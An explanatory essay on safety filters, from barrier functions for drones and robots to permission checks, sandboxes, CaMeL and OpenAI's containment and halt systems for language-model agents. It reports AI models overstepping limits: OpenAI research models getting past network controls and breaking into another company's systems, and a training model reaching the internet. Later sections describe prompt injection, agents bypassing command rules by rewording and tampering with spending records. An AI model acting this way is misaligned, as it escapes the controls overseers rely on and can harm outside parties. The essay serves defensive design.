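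Training with a filter can also reduce the need for it. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robot policies trained with a filter learned tactics that avoided unnecessary corrections. But the method depends on using the same filter in training and in operation, so the policy becomes adapted to that filter.

The drone study avoids this problem because the policy never trained with a filter. Its unfiltered results are in effect a test without the filter's protection, and they show that the policy performed well when the positions were accurate.

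### When the machine no longer matches the model

The drone filter predicts that a command to slow down will reduce the drone's speed by 2.57 metres a second within one second. If a heavily loaded drone slowed by only 1 metre a second in that time, the pair in the first example would be 141 metres apart and closing at 9 metres a second. Their h would be about 3,540 instead of 5,030, so the filter would have approved a command that left h below the required 4,000.

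Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, measured the effect of such changes. They used a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal among ten round obstacles. Their filter applied the same (1 − γ) test, with h equal to the distance from an obstacle minus the braking distance

*mass × speed² / (2 × braking force)*

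A 1-kilogram mass moving at 2 metres a second stops in 1 metre under a braking force of 2 newtons. If worn brakes supply only 0.5 newtons, it needs 4 metres, but a filter still set for 2 newtons allows only 1 metre.

The researchers varied the mass, braking force and accelerating force, and ran 100 episodes for each of five trained policies at each setting. With the old figures in the filter, collisions occurred mainly when the brakes were weak or the vehicle was heavy. Correcting the figures eliminated the collisions without retraining the policy. The filter then made more corrections for the vehicle with weak brakes.

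Keeping the limit separate lets engineers repair the filter by changing a few known numbers. But somebody has to notice that the machine has changed, just as somebody had to recut a gun's cutout cam after a refit.

Engineers can also allow for some error in advance. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) subtracts a margin from the predicted h before applying the test. In the drone example, slowing down would still pass the test with a margin of 500, since 5,030 − 500 is more than 4,000, but no action would pass with a margin of 1,500. *LBA-CBF* (2026) addresses sudden changes, such as a gust of wind or an unknown load. Its filter keeps several models of the machine, discards those that have recently predicted badly, and requires each command to be safe under all the remaining models.

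A filter can still be useful when its model is inaccurate. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports tests on 16 obstacle layouts in which the friction was lower than the filter's model assumed. At 85 percent of the assumed friction, the planner alone was unsafe on three layouts and the filtered system on none. At 70 percent, the figures were seven and one. The sample is small, but the filtered system seems to have tolerated the lower friction better than the planner alone.

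One reason may be that a barrier condition helps a system recover. Ames and colleagues acknowledge that noise and modelling errors can push a system out of its safe set, but the condition then drives it back. If h has fallen to −1,000 and γ is 0.2, the next value must be at least −800. In a hardware test from *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), h briefly became negative, and a physical safety margin prevented a collision while the filter returned the robot to the safe set.

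### Safe but stuck

A filter can enforce its safety rule and still prevent a robot from doing its job. Suppose a robot is heading for a goal directly behind a round pillar. As the robot nears the pillar, the filter removes the part of the command that points into the pillar. Because the goal is straight ahead, that part is the whole command, and the robot stops. Its position is safe, so the filter has nothing more to correct, and the main controller keeps commanding it to move forward.

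Control engineers call this an undesired equilibrium. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) defines it as a resting point that does not exist without the filter. Some are unstable and seldom matter in practice, because a slight sideways push sends the robot on around the pillar. Others are stable, so the robot drifts back after a push, and every robot that starts within a certain region gets stuck.

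Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, tried to remove the stable resting points by tuning the main controller and the filter together. In a simulation with several obstacles, the original design had three stable resting points and one unstable one. After tuning, only unstable ones remained, and every simulated run reached the goal. With one round obstacle and a simple linear controller, no tuning can do better than a single unstable resting point. Chen and colleagues note that filters can also make a system loop endlessly or move away without limit.

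The problem is different when several machines have to give way to each other. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) studies warehouse robots that, like the drones, follow fixed paths and control only their speed. The robots are deadlocked if all have stopped, none is trying to move and none has cleared the crossing.

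Drones that must fly at 7.5 metres a second or more cannot stop, but their filters can still fail to determine which drone goes first. Suppose two drones approach a right-angled crossing at the same distance and speed. Their filters make the same calculation, which favours slowing down. If both drones slow equally, they still arrive together, and they come within 100 metres of each other when each is about 71 metres from the crossing.

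Rostomyan and colleagues break such ties with preferences about which robot should yield. These preferences make one robot accelerate less than the other even before the safety limit takes effect. The researchers also give conditions under which deadlock cannot occur. Their method relies on a central controller that collects every robot's position and speed, but each drone decides for itself from broadcasts that may be wrong.

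## Language-model agents: fixed permission checks on actions

The drone filter had to predict where two aircraft would be a second later. A check on a software agent often doesn't need to predict anything, because the command it examines already includes the recipient of a message or the amount of a payment.

A language model is a neural network trained to produce text. Developers turn one into an agent by connecting it to tools, which are ordinary functions that read an email, run a command or make a payment. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe an agent as running in a loop. A control program gives the model the task and a record of earlier tool calls and their results. The model outputs either its next tool call or a statement that the task is finished. If there is a call, the control program runs it, adds the result to the record and repeats the loop.

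The model only writes text. Money moves when the control program passes a proposed payment to the bank's software, so a fixed limit can be applied between the proposal and the payment.

### One call, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a plumber's invoice, and the model proposes

*send_payment(account = 4471, amount = 85)*

A permission check then works as follows:

1. It parses the text, separating the name of the tool from the arguments, here the account and the amount.
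2. It compares them with a written policy. The policy might permit payments of up to 100 dollars to accounts on a list of suppliers.
3. It allows the call, refuses it or asks a person.
4. If it refuses, it usually returns a reason, and the model can propose something else.

*Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents, writes the decision as a function. In outline,

*decision(tool, arguments, current state, policy) = allow, ask or refuse*

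The permission check does not take the model's argument for the payment as an input, so it refuses to send 5,000 dollars however persuasive that argument is.

When several rules match a call, Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, applies rules that refuse the call first, then rules that require a person's approval, then rules that permit it. So if a company refuses every command that controls its cloud servers, an employee cannot override the refusal for a harmless command by adding a narrower permission. The documentation describes these rules as "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", and instructions in the prompt do not change them.

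### Other routes to the same effect

Percussion firing bypassed the cutout on the largest naval guns. An agent may similarly bypass a permission check by doing the same thing another way, especially if it can run commands. A rule that blocks a command matches its text, so a command written differently can start the same program. Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program and recommends sandboxing to limit file and network access.

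A sandbox restricts what a running program can reach. According to a guide from the University of Vermont, Claude Code evaluates its permission rules before a tool runs, whereas the operating system enforces the sandbox on a command and any programs it starts, whatever the command does. The sandbox doesn't govern Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files, so an organisation that wants to keep a file private needs a rule in both the permission settings and the sandbox. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, states more generally that the position of a check determines which operations it can observe and which effects it can block.

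### Checks on airline bookings

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) measured what simple checks achieve in a simulated airline's customer service. The model had a written policy to follow, but the booking tools carried out any properly formed request, including ones the policy forbade. In 78 percent of the failures by GPT-4o mini, a small model, the final booking record was wrong and no tool had reported an error.

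The researchers wrote four checks that read the booking database before a change went through. One blocked a cancellation unless the fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken made the booking eligible.

| Model | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, repeated with three times as many trials | 30.8% | 43.1% |
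| GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

Nobody has repeated the GPT-5.2 comparison, and the true gain could be close to zero. Both models are also well behind current ones, which may break such rules less often.

Still, overriding the agent helped, whereas overriding the drones' commands made no measurable difference. A likely reason is that a booking doesn't change while the agent reconsiders, but a drone keeps flying. The agent also received an explanation with each refusal and could change its plan.

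Nearly all the gain came from the cancellation check, which was right all 161 times it acted. Only 5 percent of another check's refusals were correct. A check can apply its rule perfectly and still be a bad one, so engineers need to audit each check separately. In a retail simulation whose tools already enforced their own rules, the checks added little.

The researchers chose to let a call go ahead when a check itself crashes, so that a programming error would not block legitimate work. The 1946 firing cutout also allowed firing when it failed, because a broken follower left the firing switch closed. The airline software records the crash, but the check gives no protection until somebody reads the log and repairs the check.

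### Fifty payments of 100 dollars

A cap of 100 dollars on each payment permits fifty payments of 100, or 5,000 dollars in all. Every one of them obeys the rule. To limit the total, the check has to remember what it has already approved:

*allow only if (total already paid + this payment) ≤ 500*

The two caps catch different things:

| Proposed payment | Total already paid | Cap of 100 per payment | Cap of 500 in total |
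|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | Allow | Allow |
| 100 | 400 | Allow | Allow |
| 100 | 500 | Allow | Refuse |
| 150 | 0 | Refuse | Allow |

The cap on each payment is an output bound. The cap on the total is closer to a state bound, because it limits how much money can leave the account, as long as every payment passes through the check. *TraceGrant* (2026) describes a system that tracks the remaining budget for each task, along with the evidence for arguments such as the recipient.

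A check that keeps a running total can fail in ways that a single comparison cannot. Suppose an agent with a 500-dollar cap has spent 400 dollars and proposes two payments of 100 at once. If the software checks both before recording either, both pass and the total reaches 600. To prevent this, the software should reserve the money before it sends a payment. Ten agents with separate counters could also spend 5,000 dollars between them. And if the running total is in a file that the agent can edit, the cap works only if the agent doesn't tamper with the total.

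A check with memory can also enforce rules whose details nobody knew in advance. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to refund whoever sent them money last week. A simple list of permitted tools would have to include the payment tool, and the agent could then send any amount to anyone. Their system, Sapien, can require the agent to read the list of transactions first, and then permit a payment only to a sender on that list and only for an amount listed there.

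Sapien was tested on the assumption that an attacker fully controlled the agent and could make it propose any call. The rules would have blocked 93 to 95 percent of the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks and attacks, and 62 to 85 percent in Toolathlon, which has longer tasks. In ordinary use, agents completed at most a few percent fewer tasks with Sapien than without it.

This is a demanding test because the agent's judgement does not count towards the result. But a second language model writes the rules for each task from the user's request and the tool descriptions. This model never reads outside material, so a hostile email cannot influence it, but it could still misunderstand the user and write a rule that is too loose.

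### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

Agents often read text written by strangers, such as emails and web pages, and a model may treat a sentence in that text as an instruction, which engineers call prompt injection. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025 to limit the damage from prompt injection without relying on the model to recognise it.

CaMeL separates control flow, meaning the choice and order of tool calls, from the data that those calls handle. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the design, which uses two language models and an ordinary program called an interpreter:

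1. The first model receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python. It does not read emails, web pages or other untrusted material.
2. The interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, such as a name or a summary, the interpreter passes the text to the second model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
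4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy function that examines the tool, the arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a colleague, Priya, a summary of some meeting notes. The plan has three steps: read the notes, have the second model summarise them, and email the result to Priya. If somebody has added a line to the notes telling the agent to delete a folder, the second model may well treat it as a genuine instruction. But that model cannot delete anything, and the plan does not include a deletion step.

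Under the guarantee stated in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), untrusted data can affect which planned branch the program takes but cannot add a new one. If the plan is to pay an invoice when it is overdue and file it otherwise, a false date on the invoice can still trigger the payment.

The labels help with part of this remaining risk. If the plan took Priya's address from the notes instead of the user's contacts, the summary could go to a stranger because the address was false. A policy could block sending it to anyone not allowed to read the notes. But the labels can't show whether the summary is accurate. The guarantee also covers only the influence of outside text. If the first model misreads the request and plans to email the wrong Priya, the interpreter will carry out that plan unless a policy forbids it.

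### What CaMeL costs

Estimates vary widely on how many ordinary tasks CaMeL prevents an agent from finishing. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo "comparable" to that of an agent without it. Later tests found that CaMeL prevents agents from finishing many more tasks than this suggests.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a test of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30 percent), while the paper's own system completed 59. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran five models on the same tasks without CaMeL, and four of them completed between 73 and 89 percent. The two studies may have used different models, and researchers proposing a rival system had little reason to tune CaMeL carefully, so the 30 percent figure probably understates what CaMeL can do.

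*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) compares CaMeL with its policy checks on and off. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded when CaMeL used the model MiMo-v2.5. Turning the checks on blocked every attack, but CaMeL completed far fewer tasks.

Separating plan from data makes agents complete fewer tasks even without any policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. An ordinary agent can look at the result of one call before it chooses the next. CaMeL's first model has to write a program that handles results it has not seen, which stronger models seem to do better. The reduction may therefore keep shrinking as models improve.

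Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that the guarantee does not carry over when one agent gives work to another, because text that the first agent handled as data can reach the second as part of its instructions. Their remedy is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In their multi-agent tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. The separate channels reduced task completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average.

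CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time, so they are poorly suited to a rule such as "every incident ticket must be resolved or escalated before the agent finishes". Nikolaou and colleagues add a stage that checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a diagram of every path the program could take and looks for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it returns it to the first model, which can revise the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

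### Rules about facts and rules about meaning

A permission check can enforce a rule exactly only if the records it can read show whether an action breaks the rule. Those records usually include recipients, amounts and file paths.

| Rule | What the check has to establish | Can it read the answer from records? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only approved suppliers | Whether the account is on the list | Yes |
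| Spend no more than 500 dollars a day | Today's total and the new amount | Yes |
| Change files only in the project folder | Where the file really is | Yes |
| Send no deceptive messages | What is true, and what the reader will come to believe | No |
| Do nothing harmful | The consequences, and who they affect | No |

*NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written company policies into automatic checks. The checks use facts only from tool results and what the user has written, and ignore the model's own claims. If a policy requires the customer to confirm a cancellation, the model cannot satisfy this requirement by writing that the customer has confirmed. Each decision takes microseconds. The paper compares this with having a language model read the whole conversation before every change, which made simulated airline conversations take 74 percent longer.

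A rule about facts can sometimes replace a rule about meaning. For example, a company worried about deceptive emails might require a person to approve every message to an outside address. That rule is exact, but it delays many honest messages and misses deceptive ones sent to colleagues. Similarly, a payment could pass every check in the table and still be for a bill the company paid last week.

Sapien checks some questions of meaning by using another language model to answer a narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. This is easier to answer than whether the agent is behaving well in general. But the answer depends on that model's training, so this part of the check is not a fixed limit. No filter that examines only the text of a message can be expected to catch every harmful one, because whether the words are harmful may depend on the setting.

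Some requests remove the distinction between instructions and data. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independently designed defences leave the same few cases unresolved. In one, the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Whoever wrote the file then directs the agent with the user's permission, and somebody has to judge whether the user would have wanted the result.

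### Cutting off the internet

Limiting an agent's surroundings avoids many of these questions. An agent with no internet connection cannot send a deceptive email to an outsider, however it is worded. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

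OpenAI gave more detail the following month in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese news report in 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three layers of containment. A sandbox restricts the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet.

Such barriers can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's research models got past an earlier set of network controls during a test and broke into systems belonging to another company, Hugging Face. Unlike the gun crews in the Navy's accounts, a capable agent may look for a way around a limit, so a gap can matter even if nobody would find it by accident.

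OpenAI concluded that containment alone was not enough for highly capable models, and it now monitors all their output. It also has teams of its strongest models try repeatedly to break through the barriers. This resembles a proof test, although it can reveal only the gaps that those models find.

The restriction ends when employees start using a model for real work. The model can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, because it would be of little use otherwise. At that stage, OpenAI depends more on the model's training and on monitoring.

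### A stop that somebody has to order

The network barrier works whether or not anyone suspects a problem, while a stop system works only after a person or monitor triggers it.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running on the company's research computers and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the software that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function in an experiment. The delay occurs because that software stores its permission to run for a short time before checking again. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. Unlike the airline checks, Control Room stops the models when it fails, so an outage will sometimes interrupt harmless work.

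As with the margin on the 40-mm guns, the effect of the delay depends on how fast the machine is working:

*calls after the order = calls per second × delay*

At an assumed rate of two calls a second, an agent could make up to 70 calls after a halt order. OpenAI mentions a mathematics project that used 10,000 agents. If each made one call a minute, together they could make about 5,800 calls after the order. Halting a model's output also does not undo an email it has already sent.

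Noticing a problem and deciding what to do can take much longer than 35 seconds. On 20 September 2026, a model in training gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job stopped only about two and a half hours after that. An agent making two calls a second would make about 18,000 calls in that time. OpenAI's system now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects contact with the internet, which removes the wait for a human decision but still depends on detection.

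A limit fixed in advance still applies during all these delays. Suppose an agent is making payments of 100 dollars when somebody orders a halt, and it makes 70 more calls before it stops. With only the cap on each payment, it could spend another 7,000 dollars. If it also had a total cap of 500 dollars and had already spent 300, it could spend no more than another 200.
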